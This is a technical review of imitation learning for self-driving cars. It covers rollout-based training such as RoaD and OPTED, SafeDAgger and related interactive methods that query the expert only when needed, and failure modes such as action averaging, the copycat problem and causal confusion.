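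RoaD further trained a policy that had learned from 20,000 hours of human driving. In 920 reconstructed scenes that were not used for training, the average distance between incidents rose from 0.44 to 0.63 kilometres, and the share of drives with a collision fell from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent. Some of this improvement could have come from the policy getting used to the simulator's images, so RoaD also trained a policy on the human drives rendered in the same simulator. That policy reached only 0.50 kilometres between incidents. More training on real recordings didn't help.

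RoaD raised the score from 0.28 to 0.75 on scenes built with the original rendering method, but only from 0.33 to 0.58 on scenes built with a different one, so some of the gain came from adapting to one kind of image. The team did not test it on a real road. RoaD also assumes that the human's path is still a good one to follow from a slightly different position, which is doubtful if, for example, the car has fallen behind and a gap in traffic has closed.

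### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert's labels or a human path, although the reward can be based on a human path. Canevaro and colleagues rewarded a policy for staying close to a recorded drive and tested it in nuPlan, a simulator built from drives recorded in four cities. When other cars reacted to the policy, it scored 86.5 out of 100, while the same network trained by cloning scored 32.4. The gap was much smaller against the best imitation planner they compared, which had a more elaborate design and scored 83.3. All these planners received maps and the positions of other road users, not images.

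Rendering images for reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. *OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) avoided most of it by using reinforcement learning only to train a teacher. The teacher learned in a fast simulator that represents roads and vehicles as coordinates and renders no images. It completed about 22 million short drives in roughly a day on one graphics processor. A camera-based student then drove in AlpaSim. At each step, the teacher drove on from the student's position for a few seconds in the fast simulator, and the student trained on the resulting path.

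They retrained two existing networks and tested them on 441 scenes. The score measures progress along the route and is zero for any scene with a failure:

| Training | TransFuser | VaVAM |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 26.5% | 3.9% |
| Cloning human drives in the simulator | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| RoaD's recovery step | 32.9% | 30.7% |
| OPTED | 41.8% | 37.1% |

Most of VaVAM's gain came from practice with the simulator's images and scenes, since cloning alone raised its score to 25.2 per cent. The comparison with RoaD is incomplete, because these networks output only one path and so can't choose among 64 paths. TransFuser also had at-fault collisions in 23.4 per cent of scenes, up from 10.2 per cent. Da Col and colleagues explain that it drove further before each scene ended, and that the distance between collisions was about the same. By that account, it became better at staying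 on the road but not at avoiding other vehicles.

In a separate test without images, the team compared OPTED with reinforcement learning applied directly to the student. OPTED needed 6,800 drives to reach 95 per cent of the teacher's score, while reinforcement learning needed 6.2 million. These figures exclude the teacher's 22 million drives, so OPTED reduces the amount of rendering but not the total amount of practice. The reduction is still large at the simulation speed for VaVAM, where eight processors took almost nine minutes to simulate 32 drives of 20 seconds each. At that rate, 6,800 drives would take about 31 hours and 6.2 million would take more than three years.

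Direct reinforcement learning did slightly better, with 3.47 kilometres between infractions compared with 2.86 for OPTED, because it was not limited to copying the teacher. As with PDM-Lite, the best driver was not the best teacher. A teacher with a memory of earlier events scored higher than the one the team chose, but its students managed only 56 per cent of its distance between infractions, compared with 90 per cent for students of the chosen teacher. The teacher with a memory based its decisions on earlier events, but it had not experienced those events when it was placed in the student's position, and the student could not take them into account either.

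### Made-up views and rollouts in one system

In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both remedies and measured what each added. They started from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that can keep its lane and follow a car but can't turn at intersections. They left its vision layers unchanged and trained about 5 per cent of its parameters. The training data included recorded views from positions up to a metre to the side or a few degrees off course, and situations from the policy's own rollouts in AlpaSim. For the rollouts, a program with access to the map calculated a path back to the route over two to three seconds. These paths are much like DAVE-2's labels, but they start from positions that the policy itself had reached.

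On 433 test scenes, the average score rose from 0.377 to 0.766 with training on recordings, including the made-up views, and to 0.907 after five rounds of rollouts. Leaving the rollout examples with calculated return paths out of the final training lowered the score by 0.117. Leaving out the made-up views while keeping all the rollouts lowered it by 0.063, so neither remedy fully replaced the other. Gao and colleagues suggest that made-up views cover the surroundings of every recorded frame, while rollouts cover only the positions that an earlier policy reached, but they did not test this. They also used the same 433 scenes to develop the system, which may have inflated the scores.

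The rollouts improved steering but not braking. The policy caused about 15 front collisions in the 433 scenes both before and after the rollout training, and this rose to 76 when the team turned off a hand-written rule that limits speed behind another vehicle. The calculated paths never included slowing down, so the policy had no examples of braking to learn from. RoaD's drives do include changes of speed, and its collisions fell by about half. In CARLA, where the expert labels braking too, a network retrained with RoG-DAgger slowed and moved aside for a fire engine that the original SimLingo had hit.

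## How can a learner ask for help only when it needs it?

DAgger requires the expert to supply the right action for every frame the learner sees. At 30 frames a second, that is 108,000 actions for an hour of driving. A program can supply them easily, but a human driver would soon tire, and most of the actions would be for stretches of road that the learner already handles well. SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho published in 2016, uses a second network to predict when the learner's steering is likely to be wrong, and brings in the expert only then.

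### How SafeDAgger works

The second network monitors the learner by estimating, for each camera frame, the probability that the learner's steering is close to the expert's. Zhang and Cho first called it a safety policy, although it doesn't choose driving actions. They renamed it a safety classifier in the 2017 conference version, *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*.

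The learner's deviation from the expert, $\epsilon$, is the same squared difference as in behaviour cloning, calculated for a single frame. Zhang and Cho count only the steering angle here and ignore the brake. The correct answer for the monitor, $c$, is then

$$c = \begin{cases} 0 \text{ (unsafe)} & \text{if } \epsilon > \tau \\ 1 \text{ (safe)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.0025, so a frame counts as unsafe when the two steering angles differ by more than 0.05, or 2.5 per cent of the full range from −1 to 1. With this threshold, 77.7 per cent of the first training frames counted as safe.

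Calculating $c$ takes the expert's action, which is exactly what the method tries not to ask for. The monitor therefore trains on frames that the expert has already labelled, and then predicts $c$ for new ones. Its loss is

$$L_{\text{safe}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[c_n \log p_n + (1-c_n)\log(1-p_n)\Big]$$

where $p_n$ is the monitor's probability that frame $n$ is safe. The loss is close to zero when $p_n$ is close to $c_n$, and it grows without limit as the monitor approaches certainty in the wrong answer.

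The monitor has only two hidden layers of its own and takes its input from the learner's last convolutional layer rather than the camera image. Zhang and Cho expected its task to be easier than steering, since the monitor might only need to tell a crowded road from an empty one. In a sample of frames, it seemed to flag those showing other cars or the start of a sharp curve.

The whole algorithm runs as follows:

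1. The expert drives, and a computer records a training set, $D_0$.
2. The expert drives again to produce a second set, $D_{\text{safe}}$.
3. The learner trains on $D_0$ by behaviour cloning.
4. The monitor trains on both sets.
5. A round of data collection begins.
6. The car drives. In each frame, the learner steers if the monitor's output is "safe", and the expert steers if it is "unsafe".
7. The computer keeps the flagged frames, with the expert's actions as labels, and discards the others.
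8. The flagged frames join the training set.
9. The learner retrains on the enlarged set.
10. The monitor retrains on the enlarged set and $D_{\text{safe}}$, with $c$ recalculated for the new learner.
11. The process returns to step 5 until it has run the planned number of rounds.

The second set is useful because the learner never trains on it. A network usually makes smaller errors on its training frames than on new ones, so a monitor trained only on the learner's training frames would give too few alarms.

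### One pass with five frames

The numbers in this example are invented. The expert's steering is in brackets where the algorithm never asks for it.

| Frame | Learner's steering | Monitor's probability of "safe" | Who steers | Expert's steering | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty straight | 0.00 | 0.98 | Learner | (0.01) | 0.0001 |
| 2. Gentle bend | 0.10 | 0.90 | Learner | (0.12) | 0.0004 |
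| 3. Sharp bend | 0.20 | 0.15 | Expert | 0.32 | 0.0144 |
| 4. Car ahead | 0.02 | 0.30 | Expert | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| 5. Faded lane marking | −0.05 | 0.80 | Learner | (−0.15) | 0.0100 |

DAgger would have needed five labels, while SafeDAgger needs two. The alarm in frame 3 is correct, but the one in frame 4 is false and causes an unnecessary query. In frame 5, the learner's steering error is twice the permitted amount, but SafeDAgger raises no alarm.

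We add frames 3 and 4 to the training set and retrain the learner. Suppose it now steers at 0.29 in frame 3. The squared difference falls to 0.0009, so the correct answer for that frame changes to "safe". The monitor's old outputs give an average loss of $(-\ln 0.15 - \ln 0.30)/2$, or about 1.55, on the two frames, and training reduces this loss by raising both probabilities. The monitor therefore calls on the expert less often as the learner improves.

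Frame 5 would have had the opposite effect on training, with a loss of $-\ln 0.20$, or about 1.61, but it isn't in the data. Step 7 discards every frame that the monitor passes as safe, so neither network can learn directly from a missed alarm. Older frames and $D_{\text{safe}}$ still contain examples of unsafe steering, but $D_{\text{safe}}$ comes entirely from the expert's driving, so it has few views from the places where a learner drifts.

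### The test in a racing simulator

Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, after repainting its roads to look like multi-lane highways. They trained the learner on seven tracks, with 40 other cars as traffic, and tested it on three others. The expert was a program that read the car's true position, heading and speed and the distances to other cars. It kept to its lane, and when it came up behind a slower car, it overtook if a neighbouring lane was free and braked if not. The learner received a 160-by-72-pixel image and output a steering angle and whether to brake.

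Three rounds of SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 flagged frames. For comparison, the researchers ran DAgger with the expert labelling up to 390,000 frames a round, and randomly chose the same number of these for training each round as SafeDAgger had added. Each finished policy attempted three laps of each test track without traffic and three with traffic.

The cloned learner made mistakes when it drove alone, and training it on more recorded expert driving did not fix them. With the monitor and the expert as backup, the same learner completed every lap. The expert steered for 7.11 per cent of the time without traffic and 10.81 per cent with traffic. Learners trained with SafeDAgger improved faster than those trained with DAgger, and after the third round the SafeDAgger learner drove all the test laps without help.

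That makes 18 laps. If each lap were an independent trial, a policy that failed on average once in ten laps would have a 15 per cent chance of completing all of them ($0.9^{18}$). The result is good evidence of a large improvement over cloning, but it doesn't show that the car would drive indefinitely, which was the researchers' stated goal.

### What the query count leaves out

Zhang and Cho state that DAgger made up to 39 times as many queries. That figure matches the last round, when DAgger used 390,000 labels against 10,000. The ratio was at most 13 in each of the first two rounds and about 17 over all three.

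Even these ratios overstate SafeDAgger's advantage, because DAgger's expert labelled every frame and the researchers then discarded most of the labels. Their expert was a program, so they could have drawn the random frames first and queried it only about those, and both methods would then have used the same number of labels in these rounds. The experiment does show that the learner improved more from 70,000 flagged frames than from 70,000 random ones. Zhang and Cho suggest that the monitor creates a curriculum by picking frames of suitable difficulty for the current learner. They did not compare SafeDAgger with a learner trained on all of DAgger's labels.

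The count also excludes the expert's labels for $D_0$ and $D_{\text{safe}}$. SafeDAgger reduces how many frames the expert has to label, but not how much the car has to drive. If the monitor flags one frame in ten, the car has to drive through 300,000 frames to collect 30,000 flagged ones.

### How far to trust the monitor

Zhang and Cho don't report how often the monitor missed an unsafe frame or flagged a safe one. The expert's share of the driving doesn't indicate either error rate, since a monitor that flagged 10 per cent of frames at random would produce a similar share. The completed laps show that any unsafe frames the monitor missed did not lead to a crash on three tracks in the same simulator.

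Even a perfect monitor of this kind would miss some dangers and raise some needless alarms. Because the deviation leaves out braking, a learner that holds its lane but fails to slow down behind another car counts as safe. If the expert would pass a slow car on the left and the learner passes it safely on the right, the monitor would raise an alarm even though there is no danger. A steering difference of 0.05 may be harmless on a wide empty road but cause a collision beside a barrier.

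The monitor also depends on the learner's features. If the learner's convolutional layers don't respond to an overturned lorry, the monitor can't detect it either, and may classify the frame as safe just when the learner is about to hit the lorry. Zhang and Cho argue that training on a separate set makes the monitor more robust to unfamiliar situations. Such training helps with errors in the final layers, but it can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost.

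The backup driver in the test could take over within a single frame and knew exactly where everything was. A human needs time to look up, understand the situation and take the wheel. In an extra run, Zhang and Cho trained the monitor to predict the learner's deviation one second ahead and found a similar trend. A second of warning helps, but a person who has not been watching the road may need longer.

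### Letting the human decide

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues have a human watch the learner drive and take over when the situation looks unsafe. The human keeps full control until the car is back in a safe position, so the steering feels normal and the labels should be better than those collected with a disconnected wheel. Only these recoveries are added to the training data. DAVE's team had also collected human overrides in 2004, but most of the frames in their first experiment showed the truck driving straight.

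The learner had to weave between cars parked about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. It received measurements such as its distance from the lane edges and the next obstacle, not images. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labels and then trained for five more rounds, with about 2,000 labels in each. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became erratic in later rounds. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the human's labels got worse as the learner took over more of the driving.

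Kelly and colleagues repeated the test with a real car and simulated obstacles. In about a kilometre of driving, the cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. They caution that results from so little driving have limited statistical weight.

They also used the human's takeovers to set an alarm threshold. Their learner was an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task, and they measured its "doubt" by how much the networks' outputs varied. The threshold was the average doubt at the moment of takeover, calculated over the last quarter of all takeovers. To check it, they started simulated drives from difficult positions, with an obstacle less than 8 metres ahead in each lane:

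| Doubt at the start | Collisions per km | Road departures per km |
|---|---|---|
| Below the threshold | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Above the threshold | 7.5 | 12.1 |

The SafeDAgger experiment lacks this kind of check because it compares the alarm with crashes, not with the expert's steering. The alarm clearly carries information about danger, but it misses some dangerous situations, since a policy that started below the threshold still collided about every 1.6 kilometres.

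HG-DAgger reduces the number of labels, but the human still has to pay attention throughout every drive. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for tasks where a person can't spot danger and react quickly.

### Disagreement between networks

HG-DAgger took its measure of doubt from *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018), which argues that SafeDAgger's single threshold is too strict when the vehicle is far from danger and too loose when it is close. A better rule would allow only smaller deviations near danger, but the learner can't directly measure how near danger is. EnsembleDAgger uses unfamiliarity as a substitute, assuming that a good expert rarely goes near a failure, so dangerous situations will be rare in the training data.

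The disagreement between an ensemble's networks is a rough measure of how unfamiliar an input is. The networks learn to give similar outputs on the training data, but outside it their outputs can differ. EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only if its average action is within $\tau$ of the expert's and the variance between its networks is below a second threshold, $\chi$.

Menda and colleagues tested each condition separately on a simulated pendulum that the learner had to stabilise, repeating the six rounds 30 times. Under the variance rule, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover, but under the deviation rule it sometimes did, at both thresholds they tried. The stricter threshold led to fewer failures but slower learning. The deviation rule let the learner act in unfamiliar and often dangerous states where its action happened to match the expert's.

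This result counts against SafeDAgger's definition of safety as well as its monitor. Menda and colleagues calculated the deviation from the expert's actual action at every step, which is what a perfect monitor would predict, and the failures still occurred. The variance rule had the same advantage in a simulated running robot. *EnsembleDAgger* has no driving test, but the same researchers had included a simple one in *DropoutDAgger* (2017), an earlier method that estimated uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of a single network.

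EnsembleDAgger makes data collection safer, but it was not designed to reduce queries to the expert. According to *CubeDAgger* (2025), its expert supplies an action at every time step. *BAgger*, by Cronrath, Jorge and colleagues (2018), aims for both safety and fewer queries by predicting novelty and the learner's error before querying the expert. They report that it was safer than DAgger and SafeDAgger on a robot control task.

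Familiarity is an unreliable guide to safety when the expert regularly has to pass close to danger. A driver who squeezes between parked cars every day provides many training examples of it, so the networks may agree closely on how to drive through a gap that leaves no room for error. Menda and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Concentrating on the worst manoeuvres

A monitor can also sort mistakes by type, so that the expert spends time on the learner's weakest manoeuvres. In *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bicer, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) divide unsafe frames into six classes: left turns, right turns and straight driving, each at low or high speed. Before every round, their method, Selective SafeDAgger, finds the two classes in which the learner deviates most from the expert. The expert takes over in these classes, while the learner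 may keep driving through unsafe frames of other classes if its average error there is small.

Bicer and colleagues tested the method in AirSim, a simulator from Microsoft, with a program as the expert. Selective SafeDAgger and SafeDAgger each made about 320 queries a round for ten rounds. More than 90 per cent of the selective method's queries came from high-speed turns. On three new tracks, its average deviation from the expert, in a measure that combines steering and speed, was lower each time:

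| Test track | SafeDAgger | Selective SafeDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.479 |
| 2 | 0.499 | 0.330 |
| 3 | 0.363 | 0.325 |

This comparison uses equal numbers of queries, so it is a fairer test of efficiency than Zhang and Cho's 39-fold figure. But it measures only how closely the learner copied the expert. Bicer and colleagues give no crash rates, so it is unclear whether the smaller deviations made the car safer.

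### The cost of changing drivers

Counting labels also treats ten separate one-second takeovers as no more work than a single takeover of ten seconds. For a human who has to stop another task each time, the difference is large. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, define the human's burden as

$$B = L \cdot C + D$$

where $C$ is the number of changes between robot and human control in either direction, $L$ is the time each change takes, and $D$ is the number of actions the human performs, at one unit of time each. Ten takeovers of two actions each cost $20L + 20$. Two takeovers of ten actions cost only $4L + 20$. If a change takes five units of time, the burdens are 120 and 40.

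SafeDAgger tends to switch often, because the monitor may hand control back as soon as its prediction crosses the threshold. LazyDAgger starts a takeover with a similar monitor but ends it by a different rule. While the human is in control, the system can calculate the deviation exactly from the human's action, and it returns control only when the deviation falls below a second, stricter threshold. LazyDAgger also adds noise to the human's actions so that each takeover covers a wider range of situations.

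On three simulated robots that learned to run or walk, LazyDAgger switched control between the learner and its supervisor 79, 56 and 46 per cent less often than SafeDAgger. But the supervisor kept control for longer each time, so on two of the robots SafeDAgger burdened the supervisor less when a switch took under 4.3 and 7.6 units of time respectively.

Hoque and colleagues also had a real robot arm smooth and fold a piece of cloth, with a person to help it. The robot succeeded in two of ten trials with SafeDAgger's switching rule and eight of ten with LazyDAgger's. Control changed 53 times with SafeDAgger and 21 times with LazyDAgger. Three of SafeDAgger's eight failures and both of LazyDAgger's happened because the monitor did not call for help despite a large deviation. Ten cloth trials per method can't give a miss rate for driving, but they show that missed alarms are a real problem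 for this kind of monitor.

*ThriftyDAgger* (2021), by many of the same researchers, replaces predicted deviation with two other triggers: novelty, measured by the disagreement within an ensemble, and risk, which is meant to cover familiar situations that need precision. Risk is $1 - Q$, where $Q$ is the discounted probability, learned by a separate network, that the robot will finish its task from its current state. Success counts for less the later it comes, so the risk measure mixes danger with distance from the goal. For example, with a discount of 0.99 per step, a robot certain to finish in 50 steps has $Q = 0.99^{50}$, or about 0.61, and a risk of 0.39.

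The human sets a budget, such as help in 1 per cent of time steps, and ThriftyDAgger chooses its thresholds for requesting help so that only 1 per cent of the states the robot has already visited would exceed them. With human help available, the robot succeeded every time at a simulated peg-insertion task and a real cable-routing task. In one study, ten people each supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. ThriftyDAgger raised the people's performance by 58 per cent and the robots' by 80 per cent compared with the next best method.

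These two methods are harder to apply to a moving car. LazyDAgger assumes that the robot can pause while a human takes over, which a car in traffic usually can't do. ThriftyDAgger needs a clear point at which the task has succeeded, and lane keeping has no such point. A budget also reflects the human's available time rather than the level of danger, so a small budget may leave out situations where the car needs help.

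### Collecting data only with stable controllers

All these methods decide who should drive at a given moment. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a certified version of DAgger that decides in advance whether a learner may drive at all. A network may collect data only if a mathematical test proves that its steering is stable, meaning that errors die away over time.

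The test uses four numbers, which together make up the state $x$: the car's sideways error, its heading error, and the rate at which each is changing. It looks for a function

$$V(x) = x^{\mathsf T} P x$$

that is positive whenever there is any error and falls at every step. The matrix $P$ sets how much each kind of error counts. If such a function exists, the errors must shrink towards zero. The network's hidden units respond in a curved way that is awkward to analyse exactly, so the proof relies only on the slope of each response staying between 0 and 1. If a retrained network fails the test, the program searches for nearby weights that pass. If it finds none, the previous network continues.

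Vu and colleagues also change the loss. They put the learner's steering command into the expert's planning program as the first move, have the program plan the best continuation, and measure how much the total cost rises. A steering error that is easy to correct then counts for little, even if it is large.

They tested this on a small car that drove around an indoor track at 0.15 metres per second. The car had a camera, but separate software turned its images into lane measurements, so the learner was not end-to-end in the narrow sense. The table gives the typical sideways error (the root mean square) in centimetres:

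| Training loss | Before DAgger | After DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Difference from the expert's steering | 5.65 | 4.66 |
| Rise in planning cost | 5.58 | 3.94 |
| Both, with a term for stability | 4.30 | 3.88 |

The expert's error was 4.15 centimetres. After DAgger, the network trained only to copy the expert's steering matched it most closely, with an average difference of 1.82 degrees. The network trained with the combined loss differed by 2.31 degrees but stayed closer to the path. This is direct evidence, though from only one small car, that deviation from the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy drives.

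The method doesn't save queries, since the expert labels every state the learner visits. The expert also took over when the car broke preset limits, so safety during data collection didn't depend only on the proof. The proof assumes a simplified model of the car and correct lane measurements from the camera system, and it doesn't cover obstacles. All six networks in the experiment passed the stability test, including the one trained by plain cloning, so the results don't show whether a network that failed would have driven worse.

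## What wrong lessons can a network draw from correct driving?

DAgger and similar methods collect situations that the expert's own driving misses, and they rely on the expert to label them correctly. But a network can learn the wrong thing even when the recordings cover a situation and every label is correct. It may average two safe actions into a dangerous one, or predict the driver's next action from the last one instead of from the road. It may also have to imitate an expert who reacts to things the camera can't show.

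### Averaging between valid actions

Suppose a crate lies in the middle of a wide road, and the centre of a car has to pass at least 1.2 metres to one side of it. Half of the recorded drivers pass 2 metres to the left and half pass 2 metres to the right. If the network outputs its sideways distance from the crate, $p$, with right as positive, its average squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-2)^2 = p^2 + 4$$

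The error is smallest at $p = 0$, where the car hits the crate. Passing safely on the right gives an error of 8, compared with 4 for hitting the crate.

This happens even when the drivers aren't evenly split. The squared error is always smallest at the average, so if 70 per cent of drivers pass on the right, the best prediction is $0.7 \times 2 - 0.3 \times 2 = 0.8$ metres to the right, which still hits the crate. The average clears the crate only if at least 80 per cent of drivers choose the same side. More recordings don't help, because they only make the estimate of that average more accurate.

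Using absolute error instead of squared error helps in some cases. The best prediction is then the median, which is 2 metres to the right if 70 per cent of drivers went that way. But if drivers split evenly, every value from −2 to 2 gives the same loss, including those that steer the car into the obstacle.

In practice, a network may settle on one option instead of the average, as Machado and Antonelo (2026) point out in *Diffusion-2BC*. That is fine for steering around the crate, but at an intersection the car always turns the same way.

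### Telling the network which way to go

Drivers at an intersection act differently because they have different destinations, which the camera can't show. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, add this missing information as a command, $c$, such as "turn right at the next intersection". The training program then minimises

$$\sum_i \ell\big(F(o_i, c_i),\, a_i\big)$$

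where $F$ is the network, $o_i$ the observation, $a_i$ the expert's action and $\ell$ the error between the two actions. The driver supplies the commands during recording, for example by using the turn signals. When the network is driving, they come from a passenger or a navigation program.

Codevilla and colleagues studied two designs. One feeds the command into the network alongside the image and the car's speed, but nothing forces the network to use it. In the other, each command selects its own final stage to control the car, so the right-turn stage trains only on examples with the right-turn command. They tested the method in a simulated city and on a one-fifth-scale truck in a residential area, and both vehicles followed the commands.

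A command like "turn right" specifies the turn but not other choices, such as which side of a crate to pass, and nobody labels those choices while driving.

### Outputs that keep several options

ALVINN's 30 output units could represent two directions at once, but at a fork the van often swung between them. A *diffusion model* can also represent several options, and it produces one of them each time it runs. During training, a program takes a recorded action $a_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

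$$a_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $k$ is the noise level, and $\bar\alpha_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that falls as $k$ rises. The network receives the image, the noisy action and $k$, and learns to predict the noise. To choose an action, the program starts with pure noise and removes the predicted noise in steps.

The network still trains on squared error, but the noisy action now provides most of the information it needs to predict the original action. At a noise level where the two square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, a driver who passed 2 metres to the right is about 85 times as likely to produce a noisy value of 0.5 metres as one who passed on the left. The best guess at the original action is therefore 1.95 metres, well clear of the crate. A different random start can lead to the left instead.

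Machado and Antonelo found that a network trained with plain diffusion drove inconsistently. During training, their method, Diffusion-2BC, adds a second output that predicts the expert's action directly and is trained with ordinary squared error. Both outputs share the layers that process the image, so the second helps those layers learn useful features. They remove the second output before the network drives.

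They first tested the method on pictures of toy shapes, where any point inside any shape was a correct answer. The average distance from the nearest correct point was 4.02 for plain regression, 0.68 for plain diffusion and 0.61 for Diffusion-2BC. Then they trained networks on 34 recorded routes in a CARLA town, using drawings of the road from above that did not show the intended route. The table gives the average distance driven, in the simulator's units, at the best of the saved versions that they tested:

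| Method | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 125 | 71 |
| Plain diffusion | 52 | 166 |
| Diffusion-2BC | 305 | 384 |

Plain regression took the same path every time. Plain diffusion did even worse in the training town, so being able to represent several options isn't enough for good driving. These results are preliminary because each average covers only five drives from one starting point, and the test ignored red lights and stop signs. In a separate test where the drawings did show the route, both diffusion methods completed every drive and plain regression did not, so averaging at intersections can't explain the whole advantage.

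Diffusion is also slow. Each action took about 0.32 seconds to compute on a consumer graphics card, compared with 0.05 for regression. A car at 20 metres per second travels more than 6 metres in 0.32 seconds.

Averaging can still affect current systems, as KE:SAI found in 2026 when training without route points, but developers have these ways to avoid it.

### Copying the last action

DAVE's network received one pair of images at a time, although several successive frames would have made nearby obstacles easier to detect. One reason LeCun and colleagues gave was that steering changes slowly, so the current rate of turn is an excellent predictor of the next steering angle, and a network can work out that rate by comparing frames. They warned that with several frames "the robot would simply turn in circles", but reported no test of this.

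*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem and illustrates it with a car at a red light. Suppose the driver brakes for 30 seconds, then accelerates for 30 seconds once the light turns green, making ten decisions a second, or 600 in all. A policy that always repeats the previous action is wrong only once, when the light changes. A policy that responds to the light but misjudges one frame in a hundred is wrong six times, so copying gets the better score. On the road, however, the copying policy never starts moving, because its own previous action was always to brake.

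More recordings of this kind don't change the comparison, since each one adds about 600 decisions and only one change of action.

### Causal confusion

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a more general version of the problem. Imagine a camera that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network may learn to brake when the light is on, because the two almost always go together in the recordings. When the network drives, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so it may never brake for a pedestrian. *Causal confusion* means mistaking something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. A telltale sign is that the policy drives worse when it receives more information.

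de Haan and colleagues tested this on two simple control tasks and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one version also received the previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. With this extra input, the networks needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score, or never reached it. In Pong, the network with the number predicted held-out expert actions more accurately but played worse.

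They also cite a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained one network with the car's past positions and one without them. The figures are averages, and lower perplexity means better predictions on recorded driving:

| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

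The number of collisions varied so much that this difference could be partly chance, but all three driving measures point the same way.

To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. They ran it with different subsets and kept the inputs that led to high scores. For the two control tasks, a few dozen trial runs were enough. In Pong and one other game, the method did as well as a network that had never seen the misleading number. But the method requires first separating the image into meaningful quantities that can be switched off one by one, and they tested it only on these simple tasks. Trying a subset that hides pedestrians would also be unsafe on a real road.

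A simpler remedy is to hide past actions at random during training, as Bansal and colleagues did for ChauffeurNet. In the Atari tests, this helped in only one of the three games.

### Cars that stop and don't restart

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found causal confusion in a network that received a single image and the car's speed. In the recorded driving, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, so the network learns to associate zero speed with no throttle. Once the car stops, it may never restart. The researchers call this the *inertia problem*. Leaving out the speed is a poor solution, because the network needs it to judge how much to accelerate or brake.

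One study trained networks on up to 100 hours of driving by a privileged expert in one CARLA town, then counted the drives that ended with the car standing still for at least eight seconds before time ran out. This failure became more common with more training data. In a new town with new weather and no traffic, increasing the data from 10 to 100 hours raised the share of drives that ran out of time from 4 to 42 per cent, and the success rate fell from 91 to 55 per cent. But in the new town with familiar weather, timeouts fell from 13 to 8 per cent.

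All 100 hours came from the same town, so the extra data added many more examples of waiting but little variety. A more varied collection might have given a different result.

As a remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image. This encourages the image layers to detect cues related to speed, such as free space or the colour of a traffic light, so the network depends less on the measured speed. In the new town and weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 per cent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 per cent in dense traffic, but only from 54 to 56 per cent in moderate traffic. Some cars still failed to restart, and the researchers say the method is "not a final solution".

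### Hiding the previous action

Wen and colleagues looked for copying in six simulated robots whose networks received joint positions from two moments but no speeds. They measured how well a separate program could predict each action from the nine before it. For all six robots, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth of the expert's.

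One remedy is to train two networks against each other. The policy's first layers turn the observations into a set of features, and a second network is trained to predict the previous action from those features. Training rewards the policy for matching the expert and for making the second network's predictions fail.

The policy shouldn't discard everything about the previous action, since a driver in a long bend should keep turning. The opponent therefore also receives the expert's current action. Information about the previous action that the current action already reveals doesn't improve the opponent's prediction, so training doesn't push the policy to remove it. The policy has to remove only the information about the past that isn't relevant to what to do now. Wen and colleagues also add noise to the features and penalise the policy for passing on more information than it needs.

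The table compares average rewards, where higher is better. DAgger used 1,000 expert labels, except for the humanoid, where it used 500,000:

| Simulated robot | Plain cloning | With the remedy | DAgger | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 812 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 | −54 | −15 | −10 |
| Walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
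| Half-cheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The remedy helped every robot without any new data. On the hopper, a version of it without the added noise had about ten times the plain policy's error on recorded actions, yet earned more than twice the reward. A developer choosing between the two by that error would have picked the policy that earned less reward.

None of these tests involved driving, and Wen and colleagues report that the gains with camera images were "not significant yet".

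### Is copying solved?

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls this family of faults "a standing hazard of imitation learning". It notes that remedies for one version have not been shown to work on another, except for DAgger, which is general but resource-intensive. In the robot system it describes, copying an input fits the expert's data exactly, so more data of the same kind can't remove the shortcut.

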